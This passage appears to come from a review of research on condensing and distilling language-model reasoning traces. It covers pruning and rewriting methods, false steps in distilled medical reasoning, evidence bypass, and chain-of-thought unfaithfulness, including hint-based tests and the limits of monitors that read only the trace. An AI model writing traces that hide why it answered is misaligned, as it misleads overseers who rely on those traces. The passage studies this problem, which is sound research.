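The last three rows differ largely because the methods remove different shares of the symbols (numbers, operators and logical connectives). When the target was to delete 30% of the tokens, entropy and surprisal each removed 30% of the symbols. LLMLingua-2 removed 15% of them and more than half of the common function words. If deletions were independent, a line of working with ten symbols would keep all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, under entropy or surprisal, and 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, under LLMLingua-2.

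In one example from the paper, the original trace calculates a kinetic energy as 0.5 × 1 × 2² = 2 joules. Deletion by entropy breaks this line, leaving "KE11*(2)^2 = 0.5 Joules". The trace still ends with the correct final answer, 16, so it would pass a check on that answer.

Students imitate the omissions in condensed reasoning. When asked to solve −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8, a student trained on text pruned by surprisal copied 2(x − 1) as 2(x1) and concluded that x lies between −1 and 8, when the upper limit should be 5. Later steps in a derivation use the exact results of earlier ones, so one missing sign makes the steps after it wrong, but an argument about which of several options fits a description can usually lose a few words and still make its point.

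Lyu and colleagues tested the explanation directly by forbidding the program to delete mathematical tokens. For a Llama-3.1-8B student at the 50% target, math accuracy rose from 33.3% to 60.8%, compared with 67.1% for full traces. Some of the gain could come from length, since protecting these tokens may leave more text in place. Still, the test gives good evidence of what the students were missing, which a plain comparison of accuracy doesn't.

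Deleting whole steps keeps each equation intact, and Lyu and colleagues found that it then made little difference which score chose the steps. They conclude that the scores agree on a shared backbone of important reasoning. Their own figures point elsewhere. They measured the overlap between two sets of kept steps as the number of steps in both sets divided by the number in either. If two methods each keep a random share p of the steps, the expected overlap is roughly

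p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

| Steps deleted | Overlap expected by chance | Entropy and LLMLingua-2 | Surprisal and LLMLingua-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

LLMLingua-2 and the other two scores agreed on which steps to keep about as often as random choices would, so students did about equally well on traces that kept largely different steps. A simpler reading is that many steps are interchangeable, at least across a whole dataset. Another of the paper's experiments supports this. In long traces, 30% of the steps contain phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Lyu and colleagues varied how many of these steps they deleted while keeping the total number of deleted steps fixed, and accuracy barely changed.

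### How far to rewrite

For the rewriting experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the traces under four sets of instructions, each allowing more change than the last. The median share of the new text copied from the original in runs of at least five tokens fell from 64% at the lightest level to 4% at the heaviest. The scores below are for the Llama student, trained on short traces whose target length was half that of the originals.

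| What the rewriting model could do | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full traces) | 67.1 | 35.4 |
| Remove redundant words only | 68.1 | 38.2 |
| Delete, shorten or merge steps | 58.8 | 40.6 |
| Keep only the key information | 58.0 | 22.9 |
| Replace the trace with a fixed template | 49.4 | 43.4 |

Students did worse at mathematics the more heavily their training traces were rewritten. One student trained on template rewrites had to find f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0) for f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2). It correctly identified f as undefined at x = 2, but then labeled all three values undefined too. The template has headings such as "Analysis" and "Summary", and the student had learned to write an analysis without substituting the numbers. A student trained on lightly trimmed traces substituted them and got 14/3.

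On general questions, the template gave the best score. Lyu and colleagues suggest that heavy rewriting removes noise there, because such questions allow many valid lines of argument and don't depend on one intermediate value. For these questions, rewriting can make a wandering trace more focused without removing anything the reader needs.

The evidence for heavy rewriting is fairly weak, though. Training on the third level gave a score of 22.9, far below the full traces, while the same method gave 43.0 when the target was 90% of the original length. Each figure is based on one sampled answer per question, so some of these differences may be noise. A 1.5-billion-parameter student gained nearly 13 points on general questions from the template, but the 7-billion-parameter student gained nothing from the second or third level.

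Length also varied with the instructions. At the 50% target, the lightest level kept 76% of the text, and the next two kept 57% and 61%. The advantage of light trimming in mathematics could come partly from keeping more of the text.

Another possible source of the gains on general questions is Gemini's own reasoning. The template instructions told the model to write a "superior, structured replacement from scratch" and to use the trace only for reference, which in effect made Gemini a second teacher. If the student is learning from Gemini's reasoning, the data would be more useful but would not be faithful to the trace at all.

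Lyu and colleagues had another model judge whether 800 rewrites reached the same answer as their originals. For short traces, between 91% and 99% did, with no clear trend across levels of rewriting. For long traces, the rate fell steadily from 94% at the lightest level to 86% at the heaviest. They take this to show that heavier rewriting doesn't systematically break the answer, but at the heaviest level about one in seven long traces reached a different answer, which is a lot for a training set.

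### Traces without a middle

Some deletion methods ignore content. Jia, Reisizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *EPiC*, split each trace at its blank lines and kept the first and last quarters. They reasoned that a model interprets the problem at the start of a long trace, explores in the middle, and settles on a solution at the end. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 93,000 problems with verified traces from DeepSeek-R1.

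| Training text | MATH500 | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.6 | 3.3 | 34.9 |
| Full traces | 90.2 | 46.7 | 38.4 |
| First and last quarters | 90.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| First half | 89.6 | 33.3 | 40.4 |
| Last half | 84.6 | 33.3 | 43.9 |
| Random half of the steps | 88.0 | 33.3 | 36.4 |

Removing the middle cut training time by about a third and made no difference on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The paper calls the method lossless on that test. Accuracy fell by 6.7 points on the harder AIME24, which is a difference of two problems because the test has only 30.

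Unlike Griot's students, these students still wrote at almost full length, averaging 3,109 tokens on MATH500 compared with 3,214 after training on full traces. That may be one reason they lost so little. The end of a trace is also unusually informative. One of the paper's training examples asks for the speeds of a ship and a river, and its trace ends by substituting both speeds back into all three journeys. A student that sees this ending learns how to check an answer, even without seeing how the teacher found it.

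Jia and colleagues then left the traces at full length but replaced the middle half of the content with random sentences from an encyclopedia dataset, keeping only markers such as "wait" and "hmm". The student still scored 89.4% on MATH500, a difference of four problems out of 500 from the score with intact data, which is within the margin of error. Replacing the first or last half did more harm, and replacing everything did severe harm.

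These rationales are unsound because they have unrelated sentences in the middle, where the derivation should be. Yet training on 93,000 of them taught a model mathematics about as well as training on the originals did, at least when the model could already solve 82.6% of the problems beforehand.

### One edit for many traces

Rewriting hundreds of thousands of traces with a strong model is expensive. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns*, reduce the cost by sharing edits between traces. Their method, CRAFT, works as follows:

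1. A program splits correct traces into short passages and replaces names, numbers and formulas with empty slots. "Leo has 17 pencils left" becomes a pattern that also fits other people and quantities.
2. It groups patterns with similar wording into families and selects the families that cover the most text.
3. A compressor shortens one representative passage from each family, by deletion or rewriting.
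4. The program applies that edit to every passage in the family, filling the slots with each passage's own details.

When the students' reasoning was matched for length, CRAFT used a median of 90.7% less compressor budget than rewriting each trace separately and lowered accuracy by a median of 1.21 points. Training on CRAFT's condensed traces instead of full ones had mixed results. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.4% for a 7-billion-parameter student but rose from 72.8% to 74.2% for a 14-billion-parameter student.

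Sharing edits across traces changes how errors are distributed. Suppose that a compressor spoils 1% of its edits, and that 1,000 traces contain the sentence "[amount] is above the maximum, so the price is [maximum]" with different values. If the compressor edits each trace separately, it will spoil about 10 of them, and the student will still see about 990 good versions of the step. If it applies one shared edit, there is a 99% chance that all 1,000 are fine and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are wrong. The expected number of faults is 10 in both cases, but a student can probably ignore ten scattered mistakes, whereas it will learn one that appears every time. For example, if the shared edit reduces the sentence to "so the price is [maximum]", none of the 1,000 traces will mention the comparison with the maximum.

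CRAFT's rule for choosing between rewrites may add to the risk. When a family has several candidates, the program takes the shortest one whose slots it can fill, which favours the candidate that leaves out most. The compressor does receive several real passages from the family before it writes the edit, which is a partial safeguard. Sharing each edit across passages also makes checking easier, since one person could read a few hundred edits but not the many thousands of passages they change.

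### Losses outside the benchmark

All these comparisons test whether students answer correctly. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines other behaviour in models modified to reason more briefly. The table shows four methods applied to Qwen3-8B. L1 uses reinforcement learning to control the length of the reasoning, TokenSkip deletes low-scoring tokens, and "Be concise" is an added instruction. Zeng and colleagues built the last method, which uses direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour the better response in each pair, and in their pairs the better response was also the shorter.

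| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmful agent tasks completed (lower is safer) | Multilingual accuracy | Admits a question is unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 68.8% | 55.5% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| L1, exact length | 58.8% | 61.7% | 68.2% | 79.0% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 60.3% | 75.0% |
| "Be concise" | 63.0% | 52.0% | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| DPO | 65.0% | 55.4% | 65.6% | 75.0% |

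L1 made the model clearly less safe on both safety tests, although its scores on the other two tests rose. TokenSkip mainly hurt multilingual accuracy. The effects also varied by model. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L1 hardly affected safety, but the share of unanswerable questions the model recognised fell from 51.0% to 34.6%.

Zeng and colleagues present these as losses that accuracy benchmarks miss. Their evidence for this is limited, because they report ordinary reasoning accuracy only for their own DPO models. Those models do support the claim on a small scale. After DPO, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 94.5% to 94.8%, while its rate of safe responses fell by 3.8 points. But the same training made two other models safer.

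These results bear only indirectly on condensed training data, because most of the methods shorten a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning, instructions or merging models. TokenSkip is the closest to pruning training text, although Zeng and colleagues class it as training-free. They suggest that shorter reasoning may leave a model less room to consider harm, or that changing the weights may overwrite earlier safety training, but they tested neither idea. The "be concise" row fits the first idea badly, because Qwen3-8B wrote *longer* responses to harmful prompts with that instruction (880 tokens on average, compared with 682) and was still less safe.

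Condensed data still carries this risk. The guardrail students trained on one-sentence reasoning did worse on some unfamiliar policies, and a developer who ran only ordinary safety tests would have missed the decline.

### What accuracy can say about a single rationale

A benchmark score averages over many kinds of question. If w_k is the share of questions of kind k, and Δ_k is the change in accuracy on that kind, the overall change is

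ΔA = Σ w_k Δ_k.

Suppose condensing removes every mention of price caps, and the student goes from answering every question about caps correctly to getting them all wrong. If 1% of the test questions involve a cap, overall accuracy drops by one point. On a 500-question test where a student scores about 90%, the standard error is 1.3 points, so the developer would probably not notice that the student had lost this skill.

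The loss of a step from one rationale is far harder to detect, because other rationales in the dataset may contain the same step, or the student may have known it before training. In the extreme case, the experiment with random sentences, damage to the middle of *every* trace changed the score by only four problems. A good score shows that the student's training data as a whole contained enough for that test, but not that any particular rationale was sufficient, sound or faithful to its trace.

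A low score is also ambiguous. Griot and colleagues note that it could mean that a trace lost an essential step or that the student failed to imitate the condensed format. Shorter outputs and fewer training tokens could also lower the score. Griot and colleagues describe the gap between raw and condensed training as an upper bound on the harm from corrupted reasoning, but the gap also reflects any benefits of condensing. In mathematics, the exception in their results, condensed traces helped the student finish within the length limit, and a gain like that can hide the harm from missing steps.

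Accuracy is more informative when an experiment changes one thing at a time. Protecting the mathematical tokens recovered 27 points, which showed that students needed them. A developer who suspects that condensing drops price caps could similarly restore the caps in the training rationales, train a second student, and test both students on parcels whose price would exceed the cap. If the second student did better, the condensed data had generally been missing caps. Someone would still have to read version A of the parcel trace to learn whether it had kept its cap.

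## When the answers are right, are the steps true and does the student use the evidence?

A benchmark score doesn't measure whether the steps a student writes are true, or whether its answer depends on the evidence it is given. Researchers have tested the steps by having judges read them one at a time, and the use of evidence by editing documents so that the right answer changes.

With one partial exception, the studies below use ordinary distilled traces, not condensed ones. Condensing doesn't change the training objective, and several of these studies keep a trace only if its final answer is correct, as builders of condensed data often do. False steps and neglected evidence should therefore get past the filter in condensed data in the same ways. The error rates may differ, though, because a compressor may delete false steps, or keep a mistake and delete the later sentence in which the teacher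 corrected it.

### A step-by-step audit in medicine

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning of a student model, Qwen3-8B, before and after distillation from a teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2. They used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each of 10,178 training questions, the developers collected two traces that ended in the correct answer. If the teacher gave five wrong answers in a row, they showed it the correct option and asked it to reason towards that. This produced 870 label-conditioned rationales, or 4.3% of the 20,356 traces.

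By the usual measures, the training worked well. The student answered each of 1,273 test questions 64 times, and its most frequent answer was right for 84.1% of them, up from 74.7%. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely.

Jiang and colleagues then took one trace per question, split it into steps, and gave each step separately to a judge model, Kimi-K2.6, along with the question, the options and the correct answer. They told the judge to ignore tone and fluency and to mark each step as correct, wrong or uncertain. A single false claim made a step wrong. Excluding uncertain steps, the share of the student's steps marked wrong rose from 30.6% before distillation to 50.3% after it. The rate for the teacher's own traces was 17.3%, so the student was not simply copying the teacher's mistakes.

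In one example, both versions of the student picked the right option and explained why another option was wrong. The original student's explanation was correct. The distilled student's explanation read well but made a physiological error, confusing an impaired ability to dilute with an impaired ability to concentrate.

Part of the rise in the percentage comes from length, because the distilled student wrote shorter traces. Dividing the judge's counts by the number of questions, the average trace went from 5.6 correct and 2.4 wrong steps to 3.2 of each. So the number of wrong steps grew by about a third, while the number of correct ones fell by more than 40%. Shorter steps don't explain the whole change, however. On a 500-question sample, the rate still rose from 59.1% to 77.3% when Jiang and colleagues cut all the traces into windows with the same number of words. (These rates are higher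 because each window can contain several claims.)

### How far to trust the judges

The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. GLM-4-32B, a smaller model, marked 9.7% of the original student's steps wrong and 17.3% of the distilled student's, but it gave no verdict on most steps. Counting every step without a verdict as correct shrinks the gap between the students to 1.6 points with GLM-4-32B and to 0.25 points with Hunyuan-A13B, another small judge, so these two judges add little support for a difference between the students.

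The human evidence is better. Two clinical experts independently labelled the same 450 steps, 150 each from the original student, the distilled student and the teacher, without knowing which model had written them or what the judge had decided. After weighting to match the full set of traces, the first expert's error rates were 22.8% for the original student and 35.8% for the distilled one, and the second expert's were 23.7% and 36.6%. Their error rates for the teacher were much lower, at 4.4% and 8.3%. The first expert classed 48 of 53 errors in the distilled student's steps as medically false or clinically critical, and the second classed 54 of 56 that way.

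The experts agreed with each other on 81.6% of the steps, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Still, they found almost the same increase, about 13 points. I would give the experts' figure more weight than Kimi's and estimate that roughly a third of the distilled student's steps are wrong, not half.

### When both answers are right

On 784 questions, the audited traces of both the original and the distilled student ended in the correct answer. The judge still marked 22.1% of the original student's steps on these questions as wrong, and 37.5% of the distilled student's. Across all the distilled student's traces, it marked 50.3% of steps as wrong, and 40.5% in the traces with correct answers. Keeping only the traces with correct answers as training data for another model would therefore remove some of the distilled student's bad reasoning, but the judge would still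 mark about two in five of the remaining steps as wrong.

The voting partly explains how a student can answer better while reasoning worse. Distillation turned 159 wrong votes into right ones and 40 right votes into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159, the correct option was already the original student's second most frequent answer, so a modest shift was enough to put it first. Averaged over all the questions, the share of the 64 answers that were correct rose by only 4.7 points, to 76.2%.

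Jiang and colleagues suggest that a choice among four options constrains very few of the claims in a medical explanation. The student can learn which option to prefer and how an expert's explanation sounds without learning the facts that would make each sentence true. They also found evidence against a simpler theory, that the distilled student picks an answer first and then adds reasoning to it. If it did, it should strongly favour its eventual answer before writing any reasoning, but the probability of that answer at the start fell from 0.75 to 0.64 after distillation.

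Readers also get no warning from the tone. The rate of hedging words barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42, although hedged steps were still more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones.

The few traces written with the answer shown had a surprisingly large effect. Jiang and colleagues trained another student without these traces, which made up 4.3% of the data, and audited it on 500 questions. Averaged by question, the rise in the error rate was 11.8 points instead of 16.0, so removing them reduced the rise by about a quarter. This doesn't fully isolate the effect of the hint, because the teacher received hints only on questions it kept getting wrong, so removing those traces also removed much of the data on the hardest questions. The share of hinted traces can't fully explain the rise either, since they made up 11.0% of the training data for a weaker teacher's student, whose errors rose less.

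### Where the effect shrinks or reverses

The table shows results for other students and subjects, with accuracy based on one answer per question. The students tested on GSM8K (school mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (school science) were trained on traces from those subjects. Jiang and colleagues tested the MedQA-trained student on MedMCQA, another set of medical questions.

| Student and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong steps before | Wrong steps after |
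|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 71.6% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 59.6% | 59.4% | 32.2% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4% | 92.6% | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 92.6% | 94.6% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

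Larger students had much smaller increases, perhaps because they already knew more of the facts they were learning to state. There was no clear change on ARC-Challenge, where Jiang and colleagues note that the explanations are short and closely tied to the answer. Many condensed rationales are also like this, so short text on easy questions may be relatively safe. The GSM8K increase may have another cause, since the teacher's own steps were wrong more often (8.8%) than the original student's.

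Mistral-7B is the only student in the table that clearly moved in the opposite direction from the others. It started as the weakest, and Jiang and colleagues argue that the traces supplied knowledge it lacked. But the judge was uncertain about 14.9% of its steps after distillation, compared with 0.1% before. If all the uncertain steps were wrong, its error rate would be about 57% both before and after distillation.

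### Changing the evidence

A student can also reach the right answer without using the document that supports it. Suppose the courier in the parcel example lowers its maximum from £250 to £200. A student that is given the new tariff and still answers £250 is not using the document, even though £250 was correct under the old tariff.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, ran this kind of test on questions about scientific papers. This is a different group from the one that defined usable information. They changed one fact that determined the answer, such as a number, a method's name, or whether a result improved or got worse. They then updated every sentence that depended on that fact and left the question and the rest of the paper unchanged. Automatic checks and human reviewers confirmed that each edited document in the test supported only the new answer.

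They call it evidence bypass when a model answers correctly from the original document and then gives the same answer after the edit. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main test set was QASPER, which contains questions about papers on language processing. They compared the untrained student with three versions:

- one trained on answers alone;
- one trained on teacher traces that ended in the correct answer, which is the standard recipe with a label-consistency filter;
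- one trained by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own response and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's.

| Training | Correct, original document | Correct, edited document | Evidence bypass | Claims the document supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| Answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 67.5% |
| Answer-filtered traces | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 64.2% |
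| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |

Each kind of training raised accuracy on the original documents and lowered it on the edited ones. The row for answer-filtered traces matters most here because that training is closest to how developers use condensed rationales. The student trained on those traces had a bypass rate 9.5 points higher than the untrained student's and 5.9 points higher than that of the student trained without reasoning.

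Each bypass rate covers only the questions that the model first answered correctly, so the rates aren't directly comparable between models. Multiplying each rate by the model's accuracy on the original documents gives the share of all questions on which the model kept a previously correct answer. This share rises from about 10% for the untrained student to 15% with filtered traces and 19% with on-policy distillation, so the different denominators don't explain the trend.

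When Xu and colleagues paraphrased the key passage without changing its meaning, the student kept nearly all of its gain from on-policy distillation, so general fragility doesn't seem to be the cause. When they deleted the evidence, the student correctly declined to answer only 14.4% of the time, down from 22.0%.

The student's existing beliefs may be part of the explanation. Xu and colleagues ranked the questions by how strongly the untrained student favoured the original answer without seeing any document. On-policy distillation raised bypass from 12% to 17% in the quarter of questions with the weakest preference, and from 29% to 49% in the quarter with the strongest.

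### Why one document per question isn't enough

There is a simple proof that ordinary training data can't distinguish a student that uses the evidence from one that doesn't. Let each training question qᵢ appear with a single document Dᵢ, and let f be a model that answers all of them correctly by reading the documents. Now define a model g that never reads a document, but whose output for each training question has the same probabilities as f's:

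p_g(text | qᵢ) = p_f(text | qᵢ, Dᵢ).

The two models produce the same text with the same probabilities on the training set, so they have the same loss. Any filter that uses only their text would accept both equally often. The models differ only when someone changes a document. The proof doesn't imply that training will produce g, but nothing in the data favours f over g.

Pairing each question with two documents that support different answers removes the ambiguity. A model that ignores the documents must give the two answers fixed probabilities p₀ and p₁, which can't add up to more than 1. Its average loss on the pair is

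−½(log p₀ + log p₁) ≥ log 2,

with the minimum at p₀ = p₁ = ½. A model that reads the documents can get arbitrarily close to zero.

Xu and colleagues built their remedy on this idea. The student practises on both documents, with the teacher's guidance, and an extra term compares its scores for the two short answers. If s(a | D) is the average log-probability per token of answer a given document D (and the question), the term is

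max(0, m − s(a⁰ | D⁰) + s(a¹ | D⁰)) + max(0, m − s(a¹ | D¹) + s(a⁰ | D¹)).

It is zero only when each document's own answer beats the other by at least the margin m, which they set to 0.2. An earlier method, SCOTT, varied the rationale in a similar way but left the source material unchanged.

| Training | Correct, original document | Correct, edited document | Evidence bypass | Claims the document supports |
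|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| With edited documents added | 52.1% | 38.5% | 27.2% | 62.3% |
| Paired documents, answers only | 50.5% | 42.0% | 25.3% | 63.8% |
| Full paired method | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 65.4% |
| Unpaired, teacher shown the key passage | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% | 76.0% |

The full method recovered 66% of the accuracy on edited documents that the student had lost through distillation. Across two datasets and two student sizes, it recovered between 54% and 66%. But the student still used evidence less well than before any training, when it scored 44.5% on edited documents and had a bypass rate of 20.1%.

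Adding edited documents alone made the student abandon the old answer more often but did not make it better at finding the new one. Training on paired answers without a teacher did nearly as well as the full method, so most of the benefit seems to come from contrasting the answers rather than from the teacher's reasoning.

The most encouraging result is in the last row, where Xu and colleagues told the teacher, but not the student, which passage contained the answer. The trained student did better than the untrained student on every measure in the table, so distillation doesn't have to weaken the use of evidence. However, this approach needs someone to mark the decisive passage for each question, and they didn't test whether a condensed rationale that quotes the passage would have the same effect.

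### Does a trace have to make sense?

One could argue that false steps don't matter if the student gets better answers. *State over Tokens* gives a theoretical basis for this view. It argues that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that their meaning as English may be a poor guide to what they do. The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) also argues against treating such text as a record of thought.

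An early experiment seemed to support the practical side of this view. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained small students on commonsense questions, with rationales from a teacher that had seen the label. They placed the rationale either before or after the answer, and sometimes shuffled its words. These are the results for GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions:

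| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6% |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6% |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 71.3% |

Shuffling the rationale was harmless only when it came after the answer. The student has then already answered before it writes any reasoning, so the rationale can help only by changing what the student learns in training. The right words were apparently enough for that. Fifteen of them worked as well as the full rationale, which averaged 36 tokens, while 15 words that merely resembled the answer gave almost no benefit. When the rationale came first, the student had to generate jumbled text and then answer from it, and its accuracy collapsed. Most condensed rationales come before the answer, so this experiment is weak evidence that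 their coherence doesn't matter.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested the truth of the steps more directly. For questions with a supplied text, they wrote short traces by rule, each naming the type of question and quoting the fact needed to answer it. In a second dataset, they deliberately used the wrong type and the wrong fact but kept the correct final answer. Every example in both datasets would pass a teacher-answer check.

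| Student and test | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp QA | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp QA | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO QA | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO QA | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI QA | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI QA | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

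Incorrect traces beat correct ones in three of the seven comparisons, so a true trace isn't necessary for a right answer. But correct traces beat no trace only on MARCO QA. The students seem to have benefited little from this kind of trace on the other two tests, so those tests are a weak check on whether its content matters.

Bhambri and colleagues also conclude from a statistical test that trace accuracy and answer accuracy are independent. But the test only failed to find a relationship, which doesn't show that there is none, and it covered only students trained on incorrect traces.

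The results differ on harder problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems, for which a program can check every step. The training problems had up to 15 operations, and the test also included longer ones. Some models learned from the correct traces, some from traces for unrelated problems, and some from traces with shuffled tokens in their opening sentences.

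| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From unrelated problems | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Models with completely irrelevant traces reached 82% accuracy, compared with 88% for models with no trace. On longer problems, both groups did little better than a model that always answers zero, which would score about 15%. So the content of the traces mattered a great deal once the problems were hard enough to need them. But shuffling a tenth of the sentences did not make the model's answers less accurate, even though none of the traces it wrote passed the checker.

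*Shape of Thought* (2025) also suggests that a student can learn from traces that contain some bad reasoning, but that too much lowers its accuracy. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter student on competition mathematics. It reached 19% accuracy when trained on traces that ended in wrong answers, slightly better than the 17% it reached with correct solutions written by people. They attribute this partly to valid steps within the wrong traces, and partly to model-written text being easier for another model to learn from. When they mixed in traces that were flawed throughout, accuracy fell steadily, from 23% with no flawed traces to 18% when a quarter were flawed and 8% when all were.

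### Uses that need true text

Whatever the effect on accuracy, some uses depend on the text itself, most obviously when people read it. A doctor who reads the false sentence about diluting and concentrating may remember it, and the model's correct answer makes the sentence more credible. A customer who believes the invented rate in version C of the parcel rationale will expect lighter parcels to cost less than they do.

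Readers can't be relied on to notice what a summary leaves out. Bhambri and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1's traces summarised in under 100 words, the only condensed condition in these studies. They showed 25 people the full traces and another 25 the summaries. Readers rated whether the reasoning was free of major gaps or missing steps, and gave the full traces 3.33 out of 5 and the summaries 4.54. A summary can't contain more of the reasoning than its source, unless the summariser adds some. A short, tidy text looks complete, and the people who read the summaries had no full traces to compare them with.

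The full traces were harder to read but usually trained better students than the other kinds of text, including the summaries. A developer may therefore want one text for training and another for readers.

People and programs also read traces to monitor what a model is doing, and the exact checks in the arithmetic study give reason to worry about this use. Even when Puduppully and colleagues trained a model only on valid traces, the share of its correct answers with invalid traces rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had consistent notation and correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, an error that can be found only by comparing the trace with the problem. These models were very small, so the percentages don't transfer to current systems, but a monitor that reads only the trace would have the same difficulty with any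 model.

Finally, developers reuse traces as training data, sometimes for models that are supposed to learn to judge individual steps. A false step with a correct answer attached is particularly harmful there, because it serves as an example of good reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten correct-answer traces from each of two teachers and found fundamental flaws in four from one teacher and two from the other. In one flawed trace, the teacher was counting the ways to choose four courses. It counted some choices twice and missed others, but still reached the correct total of nine. A student that learns this method will get the next counting problem wrong unless its errors also happen to cancel out.

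## Does a rationale that passes show how the teacher reached its answer?

Every step in a trace can be true even if the trace misrepresents why the teacher gave its answer. People still often treat such text as an explanation of the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It estimates that 244 of them also present this reasoning as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

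### The same text from two teachers

A label-consistency filter reads at most three things: the question x, the condensed rationale r′ and the label y. Call its verdict F(x, r′, y), where 1 means keep and 0 means reject. Suppose that teacher M prices the parcel by calculating. Teacher N settles on £250 because of the margin note, and the calculation it writes plays no part in its answer. Both traces condense to version A, "20 × 15 = 300, above the maximum, so £250." Then r′_M = r′_N, and so

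F(x, r′_M, y) = F(x, r′_N, y).

Version A reflects M's computation but not N's, so anyone who reads the verdict as measuring faithfulness to the computation will be wrong about one of the two teachers. A better judge wouldn't help, because it would still receive identical inputs for both. If the judge is a model that samples its reply, M and N have the same chance of passing. Giving the judge the full traces doesn't help if those also match.

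In practice, two models can write identical unfaithful summaries after entirely different reasoning, according to *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of models that distort the documents they summarise. The study therefore told a judge to ignore the summaries when classifying 5,640 pieces of reasoning.

The argument doesn't show that a pass is worthless as evidence. Different computations often lead to different text, and a filter can pick up the difference. By Bayes' rule,

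odds(faithful | pass) = odds(faithful) × P(pass | faithful) / P(pass | unfaithful).

A developer learns something from the filter whenever the last fraction differs from 1. Suppose that 80 of 100 traces come from real calculation, which gives the right price 95% of the time, and 20 come from copying the margin note. If the note is right, 76 calculated answers and all 20 copied ones match the label, so the share of calculated answers falls from 80% to 79%, and passing is very slight evidence against faithfulness. If the note gives the wrong price, £280, the filter removes every copied answer and keeps only calculated ones.

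A developer with more access to the teacher can tell M from N. If the developer can rerun the teacher, they can change the margin note to £280 and see whether the answer changes to match. With the teacher's token probabilities, they can measure how probable £250 was before the teacher wrote anything. With the weights, they can also inspect the model's internal activity. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses two methods for this. The logit lens translates a model's intermediate activity into likely output words, and causal mediation analysis estimates how much of an input's effect on the answer passes through the written reasoning. But a finished dataset contains only text, so someone has to run these tests while the teacher is still available.

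### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to test questions, such as a supposed expert's preferred answer. These features changed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that this design varies the hidden cause while keeping the written reasoning roughly constant, which makes it an experimental version of the argument from identical text.

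Most later tests follow the same steps:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint presumably caused the switch.
4. They count how many of the traces in these cases acknowledge the hint.

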